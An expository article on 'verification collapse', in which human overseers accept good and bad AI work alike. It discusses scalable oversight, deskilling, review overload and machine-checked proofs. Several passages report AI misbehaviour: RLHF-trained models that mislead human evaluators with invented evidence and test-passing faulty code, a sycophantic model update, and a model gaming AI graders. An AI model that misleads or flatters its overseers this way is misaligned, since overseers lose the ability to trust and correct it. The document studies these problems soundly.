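# Verification collapse: human oversight when people cannot check the work of AI

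## Checking, trusting and relying on AI

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means having people watch what an AI system produces and step in when something goes wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using a system for a specific task, and divides it into monitoring and intervention. An overseer, in this sense, is whoever has the task of accepting, rejecting or stopping the system's work. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems, to guard against the risks that remain despite technical safeguards. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) questions the premise behind such rules, that the human stays in control.

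In practice, most oversight consists of checking outputs. In one example from Gaube and colleagues, an AI tool marks possible bleeding on a head scan, and a radiologist looks at the same scan and overrides the tool if it is wrong. This can work because a scan is small enough to look at in full and the radiologist can read it without the tool. For a long time most AI output was that small, such as a label, a score or a translated sentence. An overseer who could do the task checked the output by redoing all of it, or enough of it to notice a discrepancy.

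Both conditions have weakened, most visibly in software. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). The paper also quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who says, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Bodkin and colleagues think the volume of AI's work threatens to overwhelm human overseers long before AI produces anything beyond an expert's understanding. The difficulty is greater with AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks over many steps with little human input. An agent may act faster than a person can review its work, or outside the reviewer's expertise, according to the survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026). The European Data Protection Supervisor warned in a paper on automated decisions (EDPS, 2025) that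 simply adding a human to the process does not ensure better outcomes.

### Verification and review

Verification means finding out whether a piece of work is right by a method that could show it to be wrong. Looking the work over without such a method is only review. A diligent reviewer can read every line and form an honest opinion without doing anything that would expose a well-written mistake. How much an overseer can verify depends on whether a check exists, how much effort or money it takes and when its result arrives, all of which vary greatly between tasks.

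A person can check an AI's addition exactly and immediately by adding the figures again, but this may save little work. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei gives the sum of two 900-digit numbers as an example of a task that takes about as much work to verify as to do. Other arithmetic is much easier to check than to do. In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, Cook (2024) gives the example of factoring the product of two 1000-digit primes. Finding the factors is practically impossible, but confirming them takes a split second. Cook argues that an unreliable AI is tolerable when checking an answer takes so much less work than producing it.

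Suppose the AI writes a computer program, and the overseer has a set of tests for it. Running the tests takes seconds, but somebody had to write them first, so most of the work comes before the program exists. Wei makes the general point that doing some work on a task in advance can make every later answer easier to check. But tests cover only the cases their author thought of, so a program can pass all of them and still be wrong. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) describes unit tests, which check small pieces of a program separately, as proxies for correctness that scale poorly in real use and may not suit the task or the user's expertise. Unless the overseer finds another way to check what the tests leave out, they can only review it.

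A forecast of a 70% chance of rain is consistent with a dry day, so people can't tell much about whether the forecast was good from one day's weather. They need a long record to see whether rain fell on roughly seven in ten of the days with such a forecast. This record lets them verify the forecaster, and they apply the result to the next forecast, which they must act on before they know whether it will rain.

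Advice on a ten-year strategy is the hardest to check. A company's directors can verify parts of it, such as the arithmetic and the quoted market figures. But they would have to wait ten years to see the result, and even then they may not be able to tell whether the strategy was good. They will see only one outcome, which also depends on luck and on everything else the company did, and they won't see how the rejected alternative would have turned out. Wei gives a similar example, a novel diet, which takes a moment to propose and years to verify.

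*Ascertaining Learning* (Osano, 2026), a paper on university mathematics, makes a related distinction between bounded and unbounded checks. A bounded check confirms an answer with little effort and without reconstructing it, as when a student substitutes a proposed solution back into an equation. An unbounded check, such as deciding whether an equation was the right model of the problem, takes roughly the skill needed to produce the answer unaided. It often takes more, since spotting a convincing mistake in someone else's work is harder than not making it oneself. The strategy is harder still to check, because even an overseer with every relevant skill would not find out whether it was right in time to use that knowledge.

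An expert's careful reading of an AI's work does not necessarily verify it. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) rank eight kinds of check by how sound they are and how well they resist gaming by the system under test. Formal proof checkers come first, executable tests second, human expert judgment sixth, and an AI model's own opinion last. Expert judgment ranks so low because the work under inspection can mislead the expert. Ding and colleagues conclude that human oversight is one more check whose reliability somebody has to establish. Some direct evidence supports their caution. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave people a step-by-step record of what an AI agent had done, rather than a test that the agent's answer could fail, and found that they missed small but consequential errors.

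(AI governance has a second use for the word "verification". As *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments* explains, it can also mean establishing the properties of a system that somebody else controls, for instance when that party wants to prove that it has kept to certain limits. That is a separate problem.)

### Trust and reliance

When people cannot check a piece of work, they still have to decide what to do with it, and they decide largely on trust. The standard account of trust comes from research on autopilots and industrial control. *Trust in automation*, by Lee and See, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a machine or person will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose by it. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the output.

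People tend to rely on what they trust, but not always. Lee and See mention operators who trust a system and intend to use it but have no time to engage it. Conversely, a clerk with two hundred cases to clear before lunch may doubt the software's recommendations but accept them all. This matters for oversight because a survey can find healthy scepticism in an office where staff accept every recommendation.

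Parasuraman and Riley (1997) supplied the usual terms for the two ways reliance on automation goes wrong, misuse and disuse. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead people to monitor poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, which they say is commonly caused by false alarms. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its navigation system malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Their example of disuse is operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers and lost the potential benefits.

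Misuse and disuse come in degrees. The extremes are wholesale deference, which is accepting all AI work of a given kind, and wholesale distrust, which is rejecting or refusing to use all of it, in both cases regardless of quality. Such a blanket policy causes problems when the quality of the work varies, but it is not always a mistake. Accepting every answer from a pocket calculator, for example, is wholesale deference but not misuse. Psychologists have studied two tendencies that push people toward these extremes. Automation bias is following an automated recommendation, or failing to act because none came, instead of looking for evidence oneself. Algorithm aversion is preferring human judgment even to a machine known to be more accurate. Calibrated trust, by contrast, rises and falls with how accurate the system is on the task at hand.

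### What "verification collapse" means

Several writers use "verification collapse" or similar phrases to mean different things. Osano writes that verification "collapses back into full competence", meaning that checking the work has become as demanding as doing it. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) derives a "collapse condition" for science, which holds once researchers produce claims faster than a fixed supply of human attention can check them. *Position: Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum* (2026) proposes a "Cognitive Integrity Threshold", a minimum of human comprehension below which oversight becomes a formality. The nearest parallel is a technical one in *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), a paper on AI models that learn by grading their own answers. It describes an "always-yes collapse", in which the grader approves nearly every response whether or not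 it meets the requirement. Poor answers then earn inflated rewards, and the model loses the signal it needs to improve.

Verification collapse here means that overseers accept good and bad AI work at nearly the same rate, so their approval carries almost no information. The definition covers people who approve everything, people who reject everything, and people whose decisions are effectively random. It includes both overseers who cannot tell good work from bad and those who could but have stopped checking, although the remedies would differ. It applies separately to each kind of work, since a programmer's approval may be informative about a small bug fix but not about the redesign of a large system.

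Verification collapse is narrower than the public's growing difficulty in telling real images, recordings and text from fabricated ones. In January 2026, the White House shared a photograph of an arrested protester that someone had altered to add tears and darken her skin, and millions saw it (Poynter, 2026). Poynter worries more that people will stop believing real evidence, and *The Generative AI Paradox* (Ferrara, 2026) argues that societies may rationally come to discount digital evidence altogether. That would resemble wholesale distrust, but the viewer of such a picture needs to know where it came from and whether it is authentic, while an overseer usually knows that an AI produced the work and needs to know whether it is right.

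### Acceptance rates and base rates

The definition of collapse compares an overseer's false acceptance rate, which is the share of bad work the overseer accepts, with the true acceptance rate, which is the share of good work the overseer accepts. The base rate of errors is the share of all the AI system's outputs that are bad. In the table, four imaginary overseers receive the same 100 outputs, with a base rate of 10%, so 90 are good and 10 are bad.

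| Overseer | Good work accepted (of 90) | Bad work accepted (of 10) | Bad share of accepted work | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminating | 81 | 2 | 2.4% | 89 |
| Accepts everything | 90 | 10 | 10% | 90 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | none accepted | 10 |
| Tosses a coin | 45 | 5 | 10% | 50 |

Only the discriminating overseer accepts good and bad work at different rates, 90% for good work and 20% for bad. The other three accept both at the same rate, so they are in verification collapse. If they accept any work, the share of it that is bad is the same as in the work submitted. With base rate *b* (the share of submitted work that is bad), false acceptance rate *F* and true acceptance rate *T*, the bad share of accepted work is *bF* / (*bF* + (1 − *b*)*T*), which equals *b* when *F* and *T* are equal and above zero.

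In the last column, the overseer who accepts everything makes more correct decisions than the one who can tell good outputs from bad ones. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that began with people picking out faint signals from noise, explains why. It separates how well a person can tell two states of the world apart from how readily that person says yes. Simple accuracy often mixes the two up (Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people looking for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs. In the theory's terms, verification collapse is the loss of any ability, as shown by the overseer's decisions, to tell the two states apart. Deference and distrust are the two extremes of readiness to say yes.

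Counting rejections does not solve the problem. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends that organisations measure how often their overseers reject or correct outputs, but cautions that a high rate does not by itself indicate good oversight. In the table, the overseer who rejects everything has the highest rejection rate. The measure needed is the false acceptance rate, and calculating it requires knowing which outputs were bad, which is easy for sums but close to impossible for ten-year strategies.

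Human oversight becomes harder to assess as errors become rarer. If only one output in 100 is bad, an overseer who accepts everything is right 99 times out of 100, and it takes about a thousand outputs to observe ten errors. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) adds that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, so the false acceptance rate may climb as the AI improves. The number of errors can also grow while the error rate falls. In that paper's example, AI triples the number of applications reaching a review agency while better screening halves the agency's error rate, so harmful approvals still rise by half.

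### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight is the research aim of letting people supervise systems more able than themselves. Bodkin and colleagues trace two definitions of the problem. In 2016 Dario Amodei and co-authors defined it as how to train an AI system well with only a limited amount of human oversight. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and co-authors defined it as how to supervise systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. An overseer can face either problem without the other. A fast agent doing simple bookkeeping produces more work than the overseer has time to check, while a single page of advanced mathematics may be too difficult for them to check.

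The main proposals are meant to replace a judgment that people cannot make with one that they can. In debate, AI systems argue for and against a claim and a person judges the arguments. In recursive reward modelling, other AI models do parts of the judging, in a chain that is supposed to end in human judgment. Process reward models score each step of a piece of reasoning instead of only its conclusion. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, the evidence for debate is mostly theoretical, and the evidence for step-by-step scoring comes mainly from mathematics and code. Individual steps in those fields often have answers that people can check, so success there is weak evidence that the method would work for strategy advice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes scalable oversight as a research subject but acknowledges that common approaches, including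 debate, might not extend to superhuman systems. As of October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues knew of no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production.

AI systems could also check their own work, without people. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) raises two objections. The first is that a model cannot detect the errors it makes consistently. The second is that even a perfect self-check would establish only that the work is correct, while high-stakes uses also require a person who understands the work and accepts responsibility for using it. The first objection is somewhat weaker if the checker is a different model, or a proof checker that does not share the model's mistakes. The second would still apply however much the technology improved, but a signature from someone in verification collapse would not meet the requirement, because that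 person would not understand the work.

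## How people lose the ability to check AI work

Even a careful reviewer may approve everything if there is too much work to check or the work is beyond their understanding. Training may also have made the AI's mistakes harder to see, or the reviewer may have lost the skill to judge the work through lack of practice. These causes often occur together, but they need different remedies. Hiring more reviewers, for example, helps when there is too much work but not when none of them understands it.

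### More work than hours

AI output grows with the computing power somebody is willing to pay for, whereas a reviewer's day has a fixed length. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, built an economic model around this difference. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning roughly AI that can work with broad autonomy across many tasks.)

In the model, each task has two costs and a rank from 0 to 1 based on how hard it is to automate. In the simplified version, the cost to automate a task is *i* / *K*, where *i* is the task's rank and *K* is computing power. A firm gives the task to AI once this cost falls below *w*, the wage of the person who would otherwise do it. The cost to verify the result is *wt* / *S*, where *t* is the time before anyone can see whether the result was right and *S* is the stock of human experience. A firm pays for verification only if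 it costs less than a budget *B*, which depends on what the task is worth and how much a mistake would hurt the firm.

A firm can therefore afford to verify a task only when *t* is less than *BS* / *w*. If experience halves, so does the longest delay the firm can afford. Doubling the computing power doubles the share of tasks worth automating, until that share reaches 100%.

The delay *t* ranges from milliseconds for a compiler error to years for a venture capital investment. Catalini and colleagues count all of that time as a cost, because whoever approves the work is responsible for it until the result is known. An investment proposal that takes an hour to read can therefore be extremely expensive to verify in their sense. Their notion of verification is broader than finding out whether the work is right, since a firm could cover the cost by insuring the outcome without knowing whether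 the investment was good.

The wage and the budget divide tasks into four zones:

| Zone | Cheaper for AI than for a person? | Affordable to verify? | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | A small bug fix with good tests |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | A ten-year business strategy |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | Repairing a leaking pipe |
| Pure tacit | No | No | Raising a child |

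The verifiable share is the fraction of tasks in the safe industrial zone. As computing power grows, AI becomes the cheaper option for more tasks. Those that people can afford to verify move from the artisan zone to the safe one, and the rest move from the tacit zone to the runaway one. Catalini and colleagues think this explains which products caught on first, since users can judge a chat reply, a picture or a few lines of code in seconds.

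Firms can still gain by deploying work from the runaway zone. Suppose that checking a batch of AI-written contracts costs $400 and would prevent $1,000 of expected losses. The check is worthwhile overall, but if $800 of those losses would fall on other people, the firm would be spending $400 to save itself $200. In the model, a firm's effort on checking falls to zero as its share of the harm falls to zero. Firms also have less reason to check when competitors can use the resulting tools and knowledge for free. And if buyers can't tell checked work from unchecked work, a firm that checks will struggle to charge more for it. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* describes the result in software, where systems produce more code than anyone can audit and it often ships anyway.

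Unverified work can still be good, so Catalini and colleagues calculate the hidden damage by multiplying the amount of AI work by the share that nobody has reliably verified and by how far the AI has drifted from what people wanted. If 40% of the work is unverified and 5% of that is off target, the damage affects 2% of all AI work. They expect the damage to grow because all three numbers can rise together.

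This is a theory, and much of its conclusion follows from its assumptions. The gap widens because the paper assumes that computing power lowers the cost of automation but not the cost of human verification. When the paper allows AI to check AI, verification becomes cheap too, and the authors restore the problem by assuming a large penalty for mistakes that both systems share. Experience makes verification cheaper in the main model, but an extension assumes that experts' pay rises faster than their experience, which makes verification by more experienced reviewers more expensive. Which effect is larger is an empirical question.

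The part about fixed hours needs fewer assumptions. Suppose a reviewer has 30 hours a week to check changes to a company's software, and a proper check takes half an hour, so she can check 60 a week. One change in ten is bad. She accepts 90% of the good changes she checks and 20% of the bad ones, like the discriminating overseer in the earlier table. The company's AI agents then start producing more changes, and she approves any she has no time to check.

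| Changes per week | Share she checks | Good changes accepted | Bad changes accepted | Bad changes let through per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100% | 90% | 20% | 1.2 |
| 120 | 50% | 95% | 60% | 7.2 |
| 240 | 25% | 97.5% | 80% | 19.2 |
| 600 | 10% | 99% | 92% | 55.2 |

Output has grown tenfold, and she lets through 46 times as many bad changes as before. She is just as skilled and still does 30 hours of careful work a week, but the difference between her two acceptance rates has shrunk from 70 percentage points to 7, which is close to verification collapse.

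She could instead give every change equal time, which would be three minutes each at 600 a week. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, argue that below some minimum time a reviewer can no longer work out what a change does or how it might fail, and approval becomes a ritual. The reviewer still has the authority to approve changes that nobody has the capacity to understand. They describe this loss of understanding as abrupt rather than gradual, but offer no data on where the threshold lies. An abrupt loss seems plausible for a reviewer who spreads her time evenly, but the decline is gradual for one who checks some changes properly and approves the rest without checking them.

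Romanchuk and Bondar also argue that adding automated tests can make matters worse. A reviewer in a hurry relies on the evidence that is quickest to check, the message that all the tests have passed, and spends less time reading the code. This change doesn't show up in the company's records, because an approval looks the same whether the reviewer read the code for an hour or glanced at the test results. Reviewers may well behave this way, but the extra tests also catch errors, so it doesn't follow that more bad code gets through.

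The reviewer could also let the other 540 changes wait. Romanchuk and Bondar assume that the organisation puts throughput ahead of careful checking. Without that pressure, excess work builds up in a queue rather than causing verification collapse.

### Work beyond the reviewer's skill

Extra time does little to help an overseer who wouldn't recognise good work even after a week of reading. It is hard to measure how often this happens, because nobody has the right answers for the most difficult work. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) faced this problem in *TASTE*, when they built a test of how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. They had no answer key, so they had to build one from the opinions of experienced researchers.

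Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote the proposals. For each research question, four researchers scored a set of proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better an estimated 53% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, counting only judgments in which a researcher reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, on which they estimated human agreement at 77%.

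The 53% agreement rate is the more troubling one for human oversight, because experienced people were judging AI-written work in their own field and one person's preference barely predicted another's. The 77% rate covers only cases chosen because the experts were confident and saw a large difference, so it overstates how well experts agree on ordinary proposals. Even full agreement wouldn't prove the experts right, because the labels record their opinions, not how the research turned out.

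The disagreement has other explanations besides lack of skill. Baig and colleagues found that researchers sometimes differed over whether a technique would work and sometimes had misread the proposal. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered view. If so, a shortage of time explains some of the apparent lack of skill.

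The AI models did worse than the researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the experts' preferred proposal 60% of the time. Almost all the models, including some that lead on other benchmarks, scored within two standard deviations of chance. Each score had a margin of error of about ±10 percentage points, so the test can't rank the models reliably. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*), two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. There was no visible improvement on this test, even though models had improved at other work.

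AI models do much better at research when it produces a score. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended tasks in AI research and development. Each model chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate coding agent ran the experiments for every model. Sherburn compared the models with the best human attempt at each task from a pool of 24 experts. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts, though the confidence interval was wide (1.15 to 4.37), and each run cost about a thirtieth as much.

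An overseer can see that Opus 5.5 got a higher score without being as good a researcher. So an AI system can be far more capable than its overseer and still be easy to judge, if its work leads to a result the overseer can measure. A proposal for research that nobody has done has no such result, so the overseer can judge it only as well as their own skill allows.

### Mistakes that are harder to see

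Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they preferred. If the raters miss a mistake, training rewards it along with the rest of the answer.

Training can ruin a check by removing only the mistakes that raters catch. As an extreme example, suppose a model makes 100 mistakes, 60 obvious and 40 subtle, and raters catch every obvious one and no subtle ones. Their false acceptance rate, the share of mistakes they accept, is 40%. Training then removes all the obvious mistakes. The model's work has improved, since it now makes only 40 mistakes, but the raters accept every one of them, so their false acceptance rate is 100%. This can happen even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

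Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested for the effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) by comparing models before and after RLHF. The models answered questions about a long text and wrote programs, and people had three to ten minutes to judge whether the answers were correct. After training, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but passed the tests people were likely to try.

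The models had about seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the evaluators had little time. People with an afternoon and a computer to run the programs would presumably have caught more errors. Still, the experiment shows that ordinary training can raise the false acceptance rate without anyone planning it. This is worse for human oversight than the extreme example above, because the models' work had not improved.

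Later evidence from large commercial models is less direct. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it made the model excessively flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company wrote that an added training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed. This suggests that training on approval can push a deployed model towards pleasing people, but OpenAI did not measure whether users accepted more wrong answers.

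The same pressure can exist when the grader is another AI system. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing output that an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression of a new model, not a test, but it suggests that replacing human raters with AI won't necessarily solve the problem.

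Language models are also hard to check for reasons unrelated to training on approval. Osano compares them with calculators, which are reliable at arithmetic and produce nothing outside it. A language model answers fluently even well outside the range where it is reliable, and gives no sign of where that range ends. Its step-by-step explanations help a student when they are right, but they also make its errors more persuasive.

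### Skills that fade

People learn to judge most kinds of work by doing it, and they stop doing it when it is automated. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument about industrial plants and aircraft in *Ironies of automation* (1983). Designers automate a process because they consider human operators unreliable, but leave those operators to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. Taking over is often harder than the old job because something unusual has gone wrong. Yet the operators get less practice, so their manual skill and working knowledge of the process fade.

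Bainbridge also noticed that the problem could stay hidden for a generation, because the first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand and relied on skills that their successors would never acquire. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the largest investment in training their operators. Her argument also applies to people who review AI work, but they may get no warning of a mistake in a contract or a program, whereas an operator could usually see from the instruments that the process had gone out of control.

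The best-known medical evidence comes from four centres in Poland that introduced AI for colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel. The software marks possible polyps on the screen as the doctor moves the camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared colonoscopies performed without AI at these centres before and after its introduction. The 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 procedures each. In the three months before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of the 648 patients examined without AI (22.4%). The confidence interval for the six-point drop is 1.6 to 10.5 points.

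This is a large fall for such a short time, and there are good reasons to doubt that lost skill explains all of it. The study was observational, with no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed at the centres could have contributed. Workload rose from 795 colonoscopies in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those done with AI, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers' statistical adjustments missed.

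When the doctors used AI in the second period, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still a smaller share than they had found without AI in the first. Loss of skill alone can't easily explain this. If AI helps doctors find adenomas, as intended, the result suggests that the second group of patients had fewer to find or that the doctors were more rushed. The AI may also have helped very little, and the doctors may have become worse with or without it. The study can't separate these explanations.

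Even if using AI caused the whole drop, the doctors may have got used to waiting for the software to mark adenomas, rather than forgotten how to recognise them. Such a lapse of attention would probably be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. The study also did not measure how well the doctors checked the AI's suggestions, although a doctor who misses more adenomas unaided is presumably also worse at noticing when the software has missed one.

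People at the start of their careers may never acquire the skill, a problem Catalini and colleagues call the "missing junior loop". In their simplified model, experience builds up through work and simulated practice and wears away at a steady rate *d*, so it eventually settles at (work + practice) / *d*. If AI takes over half the work and there is no simulated practice, experience eventually halves. By the rule given earlier, the longest delay over which firms can afford to verify results then halves too. Simulators could make up for some of the lost practice, but only on problems that people understand well enough to simulate. Catalini and colleagues point out that AI can do any task that someone can simulate perfectly.

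Murray cites research that found a fall of about 16% in employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI. This fits the theory, but it doesn't measure anyone's ability to check work. The cause is also uncertain. Statistics Canada found in 2026 that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

Calculators are a counterexample, since schools adopted them without the collapse in mathematical ability that people feared. Osano thinks they were safe for two reasons. Pupils learned number sense before they relied on calculators, and calculators could do only arithmetic, so pupils still had to set up problems and construct proofs themselves. Generative AI can attempt to set up problems and construct proofs too, which removes the second safeguard. Osano leaves open whether students must do the work by hand before they can judge it, or whether that is only how teachers have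 always taught mathematics.

### Is checking easier than doing?

All four causes would matter less if checking were much easier than doing the work. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, relied on this idea in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), arguing that evaluation is easier than generation in many fields, from mathematical puzzles to sport and consumer products. If he is right, people can supervise AI systems that are considerably more capable than they are, just as spectators at a chess tournament can see who won without being able to play like the winner.

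Checking work can also be harder than producing it. Anyone can write a one-line computer program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing's work of 1936 implies that no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop. Checking is harder here because the person writing the program can choose an easy case, while the checker has to deal with whatever program arrives. Similarly, a single bad line can make an ordinary program of ten thousand lines unsafe, so a reviewer has to consider every line.

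Leike's argument works best when whoever does the work must also supply something that makes it easy to check. In Cook's factoring problem, for example, the factors are both the answer and the evidence for it. Catalini and colleagues similarly distinguish "easy" from "shaky" verification. Their examples of shaky verification include thalidomide, which chemists could make before biologists could establish its long-term effects. Their examples of easy verification are mathematical proofs and predictions of how proteins fold, though the protein example seems weaker because confirming a predicted shape can take a good deal of laboratory work.

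### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematical proof is the best case for the view that checking work is easier than producing it. In a proof checker such as Lean, the author writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then tests whether each step follows from the previous ones and a few basic axioms, even if no human has read the proof. The result doesn't depend on fluent prose or on a reviewer's mathematical experience, which could fade. Checking more proofs takes more computing time but doesn't require more reviewers.

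AI systems now produce such proofs for famous problems. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, both with Lean versions, as Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The problem had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns the permanent, which is calculated from a square grid of numbers in almost the same way as the determinant, but without the minus signs. There are fast ways to calculate a determinant, but the theorem implies that there is no comparably fast way to calculate the permanent, because the number of additions and multiplications must grow faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

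A successful Lean check shows that the formal theorem follows from the axioms, provided that the kernel has no relevant bug and the author has not added an axiom or left a gap in the proof. Lean can report added axioms and gaps. These risks are small compared with the risk that a human referee will miss an error in a long proof.

The check does not settle whether the formal theorem matches what mathematicians mean by VP ≠ VNP. Formal definitions can differ from ordinary ones in ways that are easy to miss. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0, because subtraction must return a natural number and none are negative. An author who forgot this could prove a formal statement that means something quite different from what they intended.

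A slip in the definitions could be just as serious for VP ≠ VNP. Suppose someone defined the permitted calculations as additions and multiplications but accidentally allowed only positive constants. Subtraction would then be impossible, since it requires multiplying by −1. Mark Jerrum and Marc Snir proved in 1982 that the permanent is hard to calculate under that restriction. Lean would accept a proof of their much weaker theorem labelled as a proof of VP ≠ VNP. Nobody has reported such a mistake in the 2026 proofs, but ruling it out requires a person who knows the subject to read the definitions.

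People still have much less to check, because the definitions and the theorem are usually far shorter than the proof. Many people can also inspect the same few pages. But the overseer still needs the competence to check the definitions and the theorem, and someone who has never studied the permanent cannot tell whether its formal definition is right.

A proof can also pass the check without anyone understanding it. This hardly matters for deciding whether to accept the theorem, and a mathematician can build on the result without having followed every step. But a reviewer who knows only that the proof passed can't explain why the theorem is true or tell whether the method would work on a related problem.

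Outside mathematics, the main obstacle to using proof checkers is stating formally what the work should achieve. A company could in principle prove that its payroll software meets a precise specification, but if the specification contains the wrong overtime rule, the software can still underpay people. Someone who knows the rule has to read the specification to catch the error. For work such as a ten-year strategy, nobody has a formal definition of a good result, so a proof checker can't be used.

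## What can be decided when the work itself cannot be checked

Simple algebra shows why overseers who can no longer check work lean towards all-or-nothing policies, and why such a policy can be sensible.

### Why losing the check leaves two choices

Let *q* be the share of the AI system's work that is good, *B* the gain from accepting a good item and *L* the loss from accepting a bad one. The overseer accepts a share *h* of the good items and a share *f* of the bad ones (the true and false acceptance rates defined earlier). If rejecting an item costs nothing, the average value per submitted item is:

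*qhB* − (1 − *q*)*fL*

Suppose that 90% of the work is good and that a bad item does ten times as much harm as a good one does good, so *B* = 1 and *L* = 10. (Real cases vary widely in both.) An overseer uses a check that passes 95% of the good work and 20% of the bad, and she accepts whatever passes. On average, she gains 0.9 × 0.95 × 1 = 0.855 per item and loses 0.1 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.2, for a net gain of 0.655.

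Without the check she accepts good and bad work at the same rate, so *h* = *f*. The value is then that rate multiplied by *qB* − (1 − *q*)*L*, which she can't influence. If this quantity is positive, each acceptance adds value on average, so she should accept everything, and if it is negative she should accept nothing. Accepting a random half of the items gives half the value of accepting them all, which is never more than the better of those two choices gives.

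Accepting everything is better than rejecting everything when *q* is greater than *L* / (*B* + *L*), which is 10/11 in the example, or about 90.9%. Her 90% is just below that, so accepting everything would lose an average of 0.1 per item, while rejecting everything yields 0. She should therefore reject all of the work, even though nine items in ten are good. If rejection had a cost, such as paying a person to redo the task, the threshold would be lower.

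| Share of good work | Accept everything | Reject everything | Use the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −3.40 | 0 | −0.23 |
| 90% | −0.10 | 0 | 0.66 |
| 95% | 0.45 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 99% | 0.89 | 0 | 0.92 |
| 99.9% | 0.99 | 0 | 0.95 |

The check is most useful in the middle of the table. When 99.9% of the work is good, she does better to accept everything, because the check rejects 5% of the good work to catch a few bad items. When only 60% is good, so much bad work passes the check that she does better to refuse everything. Accepting or refusing everything can therefore be rational even for someone who can check.

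But she doesn't know *q*. Of two careful, unbiased managers, one could estimate that 88% of the same system's work is good and the other 93%, and they should then adopt opposite policies. Narrowing the estimate takes many outputs of known quality. Even with about 900 of them, the standard error on a 90% success rate is one percentage point, which is barely enough to tell 90% from 92%. Someone who cannot check the work lacks such outputs, and a new version of the model may have a different success rate.

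She can sometimes recover part of the loss without reading any of the work, provided she knows which kind of work is more reliable. Suppose her 100 items consist of 50 small bug fixes, of which 49 are good, and 50 redesigns, of which 41 are good. If she accepts every bug fix and refuses every redesign, she gains 49 from the good fixes and loses 10 from the bad one, a net gain of 0.39 per item. She is still in verification collapse within each kind of work, but she does much better than if she had accepted or refused all 100 items.

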